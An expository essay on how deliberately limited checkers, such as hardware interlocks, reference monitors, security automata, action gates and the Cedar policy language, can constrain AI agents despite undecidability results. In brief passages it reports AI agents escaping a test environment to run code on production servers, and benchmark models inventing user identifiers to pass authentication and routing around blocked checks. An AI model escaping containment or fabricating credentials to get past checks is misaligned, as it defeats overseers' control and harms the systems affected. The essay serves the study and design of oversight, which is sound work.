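# What a deliberately less expressive checker can verify about a general-purpose AI system

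## Why use a weaker checker, and what "weaker" means

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects something an untrusted system has produced, such as a program, an action, a proof or a computation. Engineers have long put checkers around software they could not fully analyse. General-purpose AI systems increase the need for them, because these systems write code and act through shells, email accounts and payment systems. A system that can run code can carry out almost any computation, and no procedure can predict in general what it will do. But people can completely analyse a checker that only compares a number with a limit or steps through a short table of permitted moves, and such a checker may still be enough to stop the outcome they most want to avoid.

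Two radiotherapy machines illustrate the idea simply. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, which treated tumours with electrons or X-rays under software control. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave massive overdoses. The best documented happened in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and started the beam. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, and died five months later. Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, another patient at the clinic received a fatal overdose following the same keystrokes.

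The fault was a timing error. One software routine set the machine's operating parameters from the stored mode and energy, while a separate task positioned the turntable using another part of the same stored value. If the operator corrected an entry fast enough, the turntable's position matched the new entry but the parameters still matched the old one. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch.

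The older Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on. Leveson writes in *Safeware* that AECL decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware interlocks on the Therac-25 because of what the computer could control and monitor.

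Those circuits did not represent a prescription, a patient or an editing session. They tested a physical condition, and the test worked whatever the software had done beforehand. Analysis of the software had no comparable basis. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL assigned every kind of software error the same generic failure rate, one in ten thousand per hour, and justified it by the software's past record. The circuits did have a drawback. Because they stopped the machine harmlessly, the bug went undiagnosed for as long as the Chicago centre had owned the machine.

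### Three kinds of weakness

"Weaker" can mean at least three things, which are easy to run together because a simple hardware interlock has all of them.

A checker can be weak in what its rules can express. A Turing-complete language can express any computation a computer can perform, including ones that never end. A finite-state machine is far more limited. It has a fixed, finite number of states and moves between them as it reads its input. Here the input could be a run, the sequence of observable actions a system takes on one occasion. A machine with two states, "has read a confidential file" and "has not", can enforce the rule that no email goes out after a confidential read. It takes one step per action, so it is certain to finish, and an engineer can inspect every state and every move by hand. But a finite-state machine cannot check that two counts match if the counts have no upper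 limit.

A checker can also be fixed at manufacture. No later message or program can change the function a circuit computes, so whatever engineers establish about it stays true, barring physical tampering or a hardware fault. The counters that some people have proposed building into AI chips rely on this. A fixed checker isn't necessarily simple, though: a manufacturer could put a very complicated function into silicon, and then nobody could correct its mistakes.

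Finally, a checker can be given less time or memory than the system it oversees. It then takes less compute to run, and a hard time limit guarantees that the checking ends, but neither makes the checker easier to analyse. For example, a small language model can quickly screen the output of a large one, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will let through. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) includes learned classifiers among the fast checkers that must err or abstain on some program of about their own size. A small rule language and a function that does not change help people verify a checker much more than limits on its time or memory do.

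The policy is the rule the checker enforces. A checker is sound if it never passes anything that breaks the policy. A false block is the rejection of something that complies. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so the engineering effort goes into keeping false blocks tolerable. For almost any policy about what programs in a Turing-complete language do, no sound checker can avoid false blocks entirely.

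### Rice's theorem

A question is decidable if some procedure answers it correctly for every input and always finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is not decidable. Suppose a procedure H did decide it. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs H to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. G loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong about G.

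In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and some lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reproduces the standard proof, which is short. Suppose a procedure D decides some property, and suppose that a program which runs forever and outputs nothing lacks it. (If that program has the property, work with the opposite property instead.) Pick any program q that has it. Then take any program M and input w, and build a new program that does the following on an input y:

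1. It runs M on w, in silence.
2. If that ever finishes, it does whatever q would do with y.

If M halts on w, the new program behaves exactly like q and has the property. If M does not halt on w, the new program runs forever without output and lacks the property. Running D on the new program would therefore determine whether M halts on w, for every M and w, which is impossible.

The theorem concerns only a program's behaviour. Whether a program's text contains a particular instruction is decidable, and much practical checking depends on that.

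Real computers have finite memory, so all these questions are decidable in principle. But a program with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about such programs needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps for some of them. It also needs roughly m bits of memory. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. So a checker much smaller than the programs it judges cannot be right about all of them.

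### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced a version of this problem in 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer and assumed that some of them might be malicious and could run any program they liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, a checker that compares every attempt by a program to reach a file, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The report did not try to predict what the programs would do. A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, check every relevant access, and be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

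The size condition is the main argument for weakness. Anderson applied it to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, and found 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too many for anyone to examine completely. Nor did he accept attack exercises as a substitute. A team of hired attackers that breaks in has found a flaw, but a team that fails has given no grounds for calling the system secure. (No such team that he knew of had failed.)

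### The argument that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. It calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R with input D will harm anyone. The paper constructs a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(). HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. To extend this result to AI, the paper assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and concludes that containment is incomputable.

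The proof is valid, but it depends on the words "allows it otherwise", which require a checker with no false blocks. Without that requirement, a checker could contain the machine by refusing everything, and the question becomes how much better than that it can do. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that is small but never zero. They do not separate errors that let harm through from errors that stop harmless work, and a sound checker makes only the second kind. They dismiss formal verification because it works only on restricted classes of programs, which they consider too narrow for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. But the restriction could apply only to what the machine submits for execution, not to the computation that produces it.

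The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which rests mainly on the difference between arbitrary programs and particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. This argument seems right. CSER also suggested that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That suggestion has aged less well, because agents now routinely write and run code. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities, then ran code on dozens of production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For systems like these, the restriction has to sit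 outside the AI and limit what it may submit or do.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no system can be both general and certifiably safe, a stronger claim than Alfonseca and colleagues make. He models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and asks whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next change. Rice's theorem, applied to the property "stays safe under this rule", implies that no algorithm can answer this for every program. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he classes as narrow.

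The undecidability result holds, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Consider a rewriting rule that adds two to any odd output and replaces any even output with 0, together with the policy "always answer, and never answer 0". This pair satisfies the hypotheses of the theorem. A program that answers 1 to everything becomes one that answers 3, then 5, and so on. A one-line induction proves that it always complies, because its output stays odd. We can prove this even though no algorithm can correctly decide whether every starting program will comply. The same reasoning covers an AI system that rewrites itself without limit behind a fixed gate that it cannot alter or bypass. Whatever the gate guarantees about the actions that pass through it still holds after each rewrite.

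Gumbau Mezquita also sets aside checkers that reject good evidence, because he holds that they add no trust. His central negative result about practical schemes concerns verifiers that must approve any system whose behaviour is correct on a finite set of inputs. He shows that every such verifier wrongly approves some system. This is a good argument against certification by testing, but it does not apply to a checker that reads the code and rejects whatever it cannot establish. He eventually grants that compulsory proofs and monitors written in restricted languages can work, with some loss of generality, speed or exactness, so the disagreement is largely about whether that loss is worth accepting.

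Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed sound verifier fails to certify compliant cases above some threshold of complexity, and takes this as a reason to attach proofs to individual cases. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that the problem is decidable under a set of constraints but undecidable if any one of them is removed.

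### Four ways around the theorem

HaltHarm makes a good test case, because a checker can deal with it in several ways without ever finding out whether T halts.

One option is to accept false blocks. A sound checker can scan the text of HaltHarm, find the call to HarmHumans() and reject the program. If T never halts, that is a false block. Pérez-Acle states what such a checker needs. Let O be the programs it must admit and P all the programs that comply. The checker needs a set A such that O ⊆ A ⊆ P and a procedure can check whether a program is in A. It does not have to determine exactly which programs are in P. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a format for small programs that extend an operating system's kernel, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

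The share of compliant programs that a weaker checker wrongly blocks varies widely. In an exhaustive run over 483,641 very short programs, Pérez-Acle's sound methods issued a safety certificate for 98.2 per cent, and none was wrong. A much cruder list, which admits only finite models containing no forbidden operation, covered 71.9 per cent of the compliant models with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. Some false blocks are unavoidable in principle. For any sound checker, there is a compliant program of about the checker's length that searches for a certificate of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. Because the checker is sound, the program never finds one, so it is safe but never admitted. Few people would need that program, and the false blocks that cause problems are more likely to come from crude analysis of ordinary code.

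Another way is to check only the next action. A gate is a checker that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. It can let HaltHarm run and block the call to HarmHumans() if it ever comes. For programs with a time limit, Pérez-Acle shows that no always-correct advance check can do more than a constant factor better, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation. This method suits safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows at a definite point in a run, but not liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. The gate must also be able to recognise the forbidden action, which is easy for HarmHumans() because its name is in the code.

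A designer can instead require restricted code. If the language for submissions has no unbounded loops, nobody can write HaltHarm in it for an arbitrary T, and the halting problem does not arise. Pérez-Acle's extreme example is a list of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs by their syntax, and they satisfy every policy he considers, but they do nothing interesting. A usable language has to be less restrictive than this list but more restrictive than a general programming language, and each restriction excludes some legitimate programs or makes them more awkward to write.

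The remaining way is to require whoever submits HaltHarm to attach a proof that T never halts on I. The checker goes through the proof step by step, which always ends, even though the search for a proof may not. Kang and Kim explain that a proof is necessary because safety is a claim about every input, so no list of passed tests can establish it, although a single exploit is enough to show that a program is unsafe. They also prove that any search for exploits, however well it guesses, will wrongly report "none" for infinitely many unsafe programs if it gives up after a computable number of attempts. A more capable AI system helps with this approach, because it can find more proofs while the checker stays the same size.

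A proof checker will still reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, still open when he wrote, is true. The checker has to reject it until someone supplies a proof, while a gate can let it run.

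## Which rules can be enforced by watching actions one at a time

A gate can let the Goldbach program run because the gate only has to judge the next action. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out which rules such a gate can enforce, and later papers have corrected and extended that answer. One of the most recent, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), applies the theory to an AI assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user. Suppose the assistant may transfer at most 500 dollars a day to any one recipient, and must send nothing more once the user revokes its access.

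To uphold the cap, a gate stores one number for each pair of recipient and day, namely the total it has let through so far. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v dollars, the gate tests whether the stored total plus v is at most 500. If it is, the transfer goes out and the gate adds v to the total. If not, the gate blocks the transfer and leaves the total alone, because no money has moved. Three transfers to the same recipient, Anna, on a Monday would go like this:

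| Proposed transfer | Stored total before | Test | Decision | Stored total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 + 300 ≤ 500: true | allow | 300 |
| 150 | 300 | 300 + 150 ≤ 500: true | allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 450 + 100 ≤ 500: false | block | 450 |

The assistant could still send Anna 50 dollars that day, or send 500 to someone else, whose total starts at zero. On Tuesday Anna gets a new counter, so the gate never has to subtract anything or reset a number. The date has to come from a clock the assistant cannot influence, because otherwise the assistant could get a new allowance by claiming that a new day had begun.

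To enforce the revocation rule, the gate needs only one bit of memory, as it does for the rule against sending email after reading a confidential file. A revocation sets the bit permanently, and the gate then blocks every attempt to send. Deciding what counts as sending is harder. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the rule has to cover all of them. For the assistant, these would include transfers, calendar invitations and any shell command that opens a network connection.

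### What an execution monitor has to go on

Schneider studied what he called execution monitors, which watch the steps of a running program and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples. A compiler that analyses a program's text is not an execution monitor, because it can draw conclusions about runs that have not happened, while an execution monitor has only the steps so far and the one about to happen.

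Because the monitor observes only one run, it can enforce only policies that each run meets or breaks on its own. This excludes rules that depend on comparing several runs, as many rules about leaking information do.

The monitor also cannot rely on what the program does later. Suppose a policy rejected a partial run but accepted a longer run that began with it. The monitor would have to stop the program before it completed the partial run, because the program might end there. That would also prevent the longer run, which the policy accepts. So if a policy is enforceable, once a run violates it, no continuation can make the run acceptable. And because the monitor has to step in at a definite moment, every run that violates the policy must do so after finitely many steps.

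Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which are usually defined using bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that no continuation can make compliant. If P is the set of compliant runs, then P is a safety property when every run outside P has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every x ∉ P there is a number n such that x[1..n]·y ∉ P for every continuation y, where x[1..n] is the first n actions of x. For example, transfers of 300, 150 and 100 dollars to Anna on one day form a bad prefix for the cap, because the assistant has already transferred 550 dollars and no later action can change that. The first two transfers alone form a good prefix, since a compliant run can begin with them.

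A liveness property, by contrast, is one where every finite run has some continuation that complies. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property because, however long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation could still come next. A monitor therefore never reaches a point at which it could detect a violation. Schneider's example is the rule that no user is forever denied a resource. Many practical rules mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so an engineer can at least split a mixed rule and have a monitor enforce the safety part.

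Monitors for safety properties can also be combined. Two monitors run one after the other enforce both policies, so people can write and check separate gates for the cap and the revocation rule. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. For example, a gate with a cap of 400 dollars keeps total transfers under 500, but it wrongly blocks transfers that would bring the total to between 400 and 500.

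### Security automata

Schneider gave monitors a standard form, the security automaton. It has a set of states, including at least one starting state; a set of possible inputs; and a transition function that lists where each input leads from each state. The monitor feeds the automaton each step the program is about to take. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, the program takes the step and the automaton moves. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. The automaton for revocation has two states and lacks only a transition for sending while in the "revoked" state.

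A diagram of the cap would need a separate node for every possible total. Schneider therefore also writes automata as variables with guarded commands, each of which consists of a test and an update to carry out if the test succeeds. In that style the whole cap is one line:

transfer(k, v) on day w, and spent[k, w] + v ≤ 500 → spent[k, w] := spent[k, w] + v

A transfer that fails the test has no transition, so the automaton rejects it.

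Terminating an assistant for proposing one transfer too many seems excessive, so the gate in the example refuses the transfer and lets the assistant carry on. Schneider found that monitors that may either terminate a program or notify it of the refusal can enforce the same policies as monitors that only terminate. A monitor that always had to let the program continue could enforce fewer policies, because some policies can leave a program with no acceptable next step.

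### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider proved that every policy an execution monitor can enforce is a safety property, but he also pointed out that some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. One example is the rule that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because every violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

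Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this observation into a general condition in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divide actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks, failures and administrators' changes to users' permissions. One of their example rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, and another requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Both are safety properties, but only the first is enforceable, because the monitor can block the login that would break it but can't stop the clock tick that would break the second.

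Basin and colleagues prove that three conditions are necessary and sufficient for a monitor to enforce a policy. Every run that breaks the policy must have a bad prefix ending in an action the monitor can prevent, the empty run must comply, and some procedure must be able to decide whether a finite run can still turn out compliant. Schneider had not proved that his own conditions were both necessary and sufficient.

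The gate can enforce both of the assistant's rules. It cannot stop the user from revoking access, but only a later send would break that rule. It cannot control the arrival of midnight either, but that only adds to the allowance. The gate could not enforce a rule that the account must always hold at least 1,000 dollars if the bank can deduct fees without going through the gate. It also could not enforce a rule that the assistant must refund unhappy customers within a day. Rules like these are common, and enforcing them takes something that can start actions itself as well as block them.

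### Reading, monitoring and rewriting programs

Two alternatives to a gate are analysing a program before it runs and changing the program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compared all three methods in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* by the difficulty of the problem each has to solve.

Static analysis must accept or reject a program in finite time before it runs, so the policies it can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. For example, an analyser can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps by simulating every case, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time. But no analyser can decide whether an arbitrary program never writes to the boot sector of the disk, because that would solve the halting problem.

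A monitor can enforce the boot-sector policy by blocking the write when the program attempts it, just as the payments gate enforces the cap with one addition and one comparison per transfer. Hamlen and colleagues show that the policies a monitor can enforce all lie within a class called the co-recursively enumerable properties. For these policies, a search procedure will eventually find the violation in any program that can commit one, but may run forever if the program complies. Every decidable policy also belongs to this class, so in principle a monitor can enforce whatever static analysis can (except the policy that rejects every program). In practice, static analysis has the advantage that it does not slow the program down and finds the problem before the program runs, rather than partway through its work.

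Program rewriting changes an untrusted program so that it complies with a policy, while preserving the behaviour of programs that already complied. It can enforce some policies that no monitor can. For example, administrators may want to hide a file by requiring every untrusted program to behave as it would if the file did not exist. A monitor would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place, but a rewriter only has to change the program so that directory listings omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and programs that would have reacted to it no longer can, so nobody needs to determine which kind a program is. However, no rewriter can enforce "the program halts on at least one input" if it must preserve the set of inputs on which a compliant program halts. Because of such gaps, the policies that rewriting can enforce do not match any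 level of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems.

The same paper corrects Schneider's earlier account, which classed too many policies as enforceable. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The policy is that such announcements must be true. A monitor can detect a false announcement when the first program uses the resource again, but by then two programs are sharing it. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to predict what the program would do and block the announcement. Schneider's conditions counted this policy as enforceable because each violation can eventually be detected. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that monitors can enforce only policies that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting.

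In this example, the monitor could make the announcement true if it could block later uses of the resource. A gate on an AI agent can likewise enforce a promise such as "I will not email this customer again" by blocking later emails to that customer, as long as every email passes through the gate.

### Holding actions back

The monitors described so far could only let an action through or stop it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) considered monitors that change the stream of actions. A suppression automaton can drop single actions without ending the program, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. They judged these monitors by soundness and by transparency, which requires a monitor to preserve the meaning of runs that already comply.

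The later paper *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the assistant issues a payment, the automaton holds it back but reports to the assistant that it has gone out. The automaton releases the payment only once a confirmation follows, and it releases the two together, so an outside observer sees only confirmed payments. If the assistant's run complies with the rule, every action in it is eventually released.

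The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. Whenever the run so far complies, the automaton can release the actions it has held back. The class includes all safety properties, as well as rules that let a transaction break a condition partway through as long as it restores the condition by the end.

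Whether the payment rule belongs in this class depends on whether one confirmation settles all outstanding payments. If it does, the run complies with the rule at every confirmation. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the run could go: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment there is always one outstanding, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem with resources that a program must eventually close. Their proof assumes that the output must match the input action for action. If reordering independent payments does no harm, a monitor could release each payment together with its confirmation.

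A more serious limitation is that a monitor cannot hold back an action while it waits for the outside world to respond to that action. For example, it cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, inspect what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email. Whether the edit automaton can enforce the payments rule therefore depends on who confirms the payment. If the user does, the automaton works well, because the user can approve a payment while it sits in a queue. If the recipient's bank does, the automaton will hold the payment forever, because the bank can only confirm money that has arrived.

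### What more memory buys

Security automata may have infinitely many states, but real monitors have finite memory. Schneider thought this mattered little in practice, because the policies people enforced needed only modest storage. His example of a policy that needs unlimited storage is rather artificial. It requires a variable to always equal the sum of its earlier values.

A finite-state machine has enough memory to enforce some of the assistant's rules, but not all of them. Revocation takes one bit. A cap for a single known recipient takes 501 states if amounts are in whole dollars, one for each total from 0 to 500. More generally, if a counter only goes up and the gate compares it only with fixed limits, it can stop at one above the highest limit, because all larger values give the same answers. But the assistant may pay people whom nobody listed in advance, and a fixed table of states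 cannot store their names.

Automata for such cases have registers, storage cells that hold data from one action so that the automaton can compare it with data in a later one. A gate with a register can enforce the rule that only the person who logged in may open the account, by storing the name at login and checking each later request against it. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) notes that registers whose values can only be compared for equality typically cannot count. The paper's own monitors use counters, which they can set to zero, increase by one and compare with each other. Ray combines registers and counters, with a separate counter for each recipient and day that starts at zero when first needed. Storage then grows with the number of recipients, but the time to find the right counter grows only with the logarithm of that number.

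Some rules need more than this. "Total refunds must never exceed total payments received" is a safety property, but it compares two totals that have no upper limit, which is beyond any finite-state machine. A rule from Basin and colleagues needs a stack: after a failure, the system must undo its previous actions in reverse order before it does anything else. No finite-state automaton can recognise the runs that comply with it. (A monitor can enforce the rule only if it can also prevent failures, because a second failure in the middle of the undoing would itself break the rule.)

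When a checker has more memory, people can establish less about the rules it enforces. Basin and colleagues show that a procedure can determine whether a policy is enforceable if a finite-state automaton describes it, but no procedure can do this for every policy described by an automaton with a stack. Similarly, if a checker has two counters that can go down as well as up, no procedure can determine in every case whether its rules will ever block anything. Separate counters that only go up are enough for most caps, quotas and rate limits, so there is little reason to use a more powerful checker for them.

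### When actions cannot be undone

AI agents often act on systems that belong to other people, and a gate cannot recall a transfer or an email once it has gone out. Ray built this limit into the model, where the gate must allow each proposed action, block it or replace it with another, based on the actions that have already taken effect. The gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing, at any step, when all the agent's proposals comply, so a transparent gate cannot delay a compliant agent's actions.

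Ray's first theorem applies to any policy that at least one run satisfies, and to any fixed kind of automaton the gate might use, such as one with registers and certain counters. A gate using that kind of automaton can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind can recognise the policy's good prefixes.

One direction is straightforward. If an automaton recognises the good prefixes, the gate runs it and refuses exactly those actions that would turn a good prefix into a bad one, as the payments gate does with its counter. No bad prefix takes effect, and the gate never blocks an agent that complies, because such an agent never proposes an action that would complete a bad prefix.

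For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some run x breaks the policy even though every finite prefix of x is also the beginning of some compliant run. Let the agent propose the actions of x one by one. At each step, transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action if the agent is on a compliant run. The gate receives the same information when the agent is on x, so it must allow the action there too. It therefore allows all of x and is not sound. Randomizing the gate's decisions does not help, because it would still have to allow each action, and therefore all of x, with probability one.

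The gate gives us the automaton we still need. The automaton accepts a finite run if the gate allows every action in it, and the runs it accepts are exactly the good prefixes.

The proof shows why such a gate cannot ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the assistant proposes the first payment, the gate must respond immediately. Blocking the payment would interfere with a run in which the assistant obtains confirmation in the next step. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the rule is broken and the money is already gone. Replacing the payment with a different action would also interfere with the compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment changes nothing. An edit automaton avoids this problem only because its model lets it postpone the decision.

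The gate can enforce a related safety property: no new payment may start while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This takes one bit of memory and limits the damage to a single unconfirmed payment, but it does not make anyone confirm that payment. Schneider's automaton for an online seller has the same gap. Once a customer has paid, it prevents the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

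Ray shows that even a gate that can carry out any computation can enforce only safety properties whose good prefixes are decidable. The restriction to safety therefore comes from having to decide immediately about irreversible actions, rather than from using a weak checker. A simple gate cannot enforce some safety properties that need more memory or harder calculations, but it enforces rules like the cap as well as a more powerful gate would.

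Letting the gate substitute actions does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce either, but it can make the gate less disruptive. For example, if the user accepts part payments, the gate could send Anna the 50 dollars left in her allowance instead of blocking the 100-dollar transfer.

The theorem makes one large assumption, which is that when a gate's rule refers to a fact the automaton cannot work out for itself, something else always supplies the right answer. The cap and the revocation rule need little more than an accurate date and a reliable record of who received what. Ray's third rule, that the assistant must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list, needs more. The gate can look up the recipient, but a fallible judge, such as a language model, has to classify the text as containing personal information or not, and the guarantee is only as reliable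 as that classification.

### Gates on language-model agents

Developers have begun to build gates of this kind for agents that run on language models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one that checks each tool call against rules about the order of actions. If the model does not produce a compliant call, the system prompts it again, and after a set number of attempts it returns an error instead. The paper proves that if the run so far complies, it still complies after any call the system returns, so by induction the whole run complies, however the model chose its calls.

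A recent survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), describes the guarantees of runtime monitors as covering only one step or a short horizon. This seems too harsh for safety properties, because a gate that stores the relevant history and checks every step enforces the rule for as long as the agent runs. The survey's distinction between safe actions and a safely completed task is more convincing, since an assistant that pays the wrong person 500 dollars every day can still stay within the spending cap.

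The survey also reports that models on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, invented user identifiers to pass authentication and found other unsafe routes when a check blocked one. The payments gate would stop some of these workarounds. If a model split the 100-dollar transfer into ten transfers of 10 dollars, only five would go through, and the soundness proof covers every other sequence of proposals too. But the gate counts by recipient, so if Anna has a second account under another name, it will start a second counter for her.

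*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a deterministic gate raised agents' success rate on its benchmark by blocking some forbidden actions. The benchmark let agents carry out actions that broke the policy and then scored the system's final state. Some of these actions silently corrupted that state, and the agent could then no longer complete the task. When the gate blocked them, the agent still had a chance to do the task properly.

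## Rule languages that are limited so that the rules can be analysed

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are short Python functions. Engineers can read and test them, but Python is Turing-complete, so no tool can reliably work out what an arbitrary Python rule permits. This becomes a problem when an organisation has hundreds of rules and needs to know whether an edited rule permits anything that the old version blocked. If the rules are in a sufficiently limited language, a program can check this for every possible request.

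### What Cedar leaves out

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language of the same name, designed with such questions in mind. Amazon Web Services uses it at scale for authorization, which means deciding who may do what in a system with many users. An application sends Cedar each request in four parts: who wants to act, the action, its target, and other facts such as the time. Each policy states which requests it applies to and whether it permits or forbids them. In a to-do list app, for example, one policy permits users to do anything with lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. It denies all other requests, including those that no policy matches.

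A Cedar policy cannot change data, read a file or remember earlier requests, and it has no general loops. It can add, subtract and compare whole numbers, but multiply them only by constants. Evaluation therefore always finishes, and the order of the policies makes no difference. Because a policy cannot remember earlier requests, it cannot keep the running total for the payments assistant's 500-dollar cap. The application has to keep the total and include it in each request.

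Before the policies go into use, a validator can check them against a schema, which lists the application's kinds of user, resource and action and the attributes of each. The validator finds most errors that would stop a policy's evaluation, such as a reference to a missing attribute. Such an error is dangerous in a forbid policy because Cedar applies a policy only if it evaluates to true, so the policy would fail to block the requests it was meant to block. The validator also warns about policies that can never apply.

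### Questions a solver can answer

A second tool, the symbolic compiler, translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The formulas can involve numbers, strings and sets. Let r be a request whose details are unknown. If a set of policies contains the permit conditions p₁ to pₘ and the forbid conditions f₁ to fₙ, then

Allowed(r) = (p₁(r) ∨ … ∨ pₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(f₁(r) ∨ … ∨ fₙ(r))

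where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". To find out whether new policies permit anything that the old ones denied, the solver looks for a request r that satisfies

Allowed_new(r) ∧ ¬Allowed_old(r)

If the new policies permit any request that the old ones denied, the solver produces one as a counterexample. Otherwise, the new policies are no more permissive than the old ones. Suppose the assistant's old policy permitted a transfer if the amount was at most 500 dollars and the recipient was on an approved list, and somebody typed "or" instead of "and" in the new version. The solver might then return a transfer of 10,000 dollars to an approved recipient. Testing would reveal the mistake only if somebody thought to try such a case.

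The compiler also treats users' attributes and group memberships as unknown, so the answer covers every state the application's data could be in. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, the original policies let all users see the lists they own and let everyone but interns create lists. An engineer replaces these with one policy that permits both actions to everyone but interns. The new version permits nothing extra, but the solver finds a request that only the old version allowed, in which an intern tries to see his own lists.

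This only works if the solver always finishes, and group membership makes that hard to guarantee. Without further information, the solver might produce a false counterexample in which teams A and B belong to each other. The problem becomes undecidable if this is ruled out with a statement that no team can belong to itself, directly or through other teams, because the statement covers all teams. Solvers then time out or return "unknown". Cedar's compiler needs to state the condition only for the entities a policy can refer to, and their number is limited because Cedar policies have no general loops. Cutler and colleagues prove that this is enough for the analysis to find every difference and report no false ones, provided the policies pass the validator.

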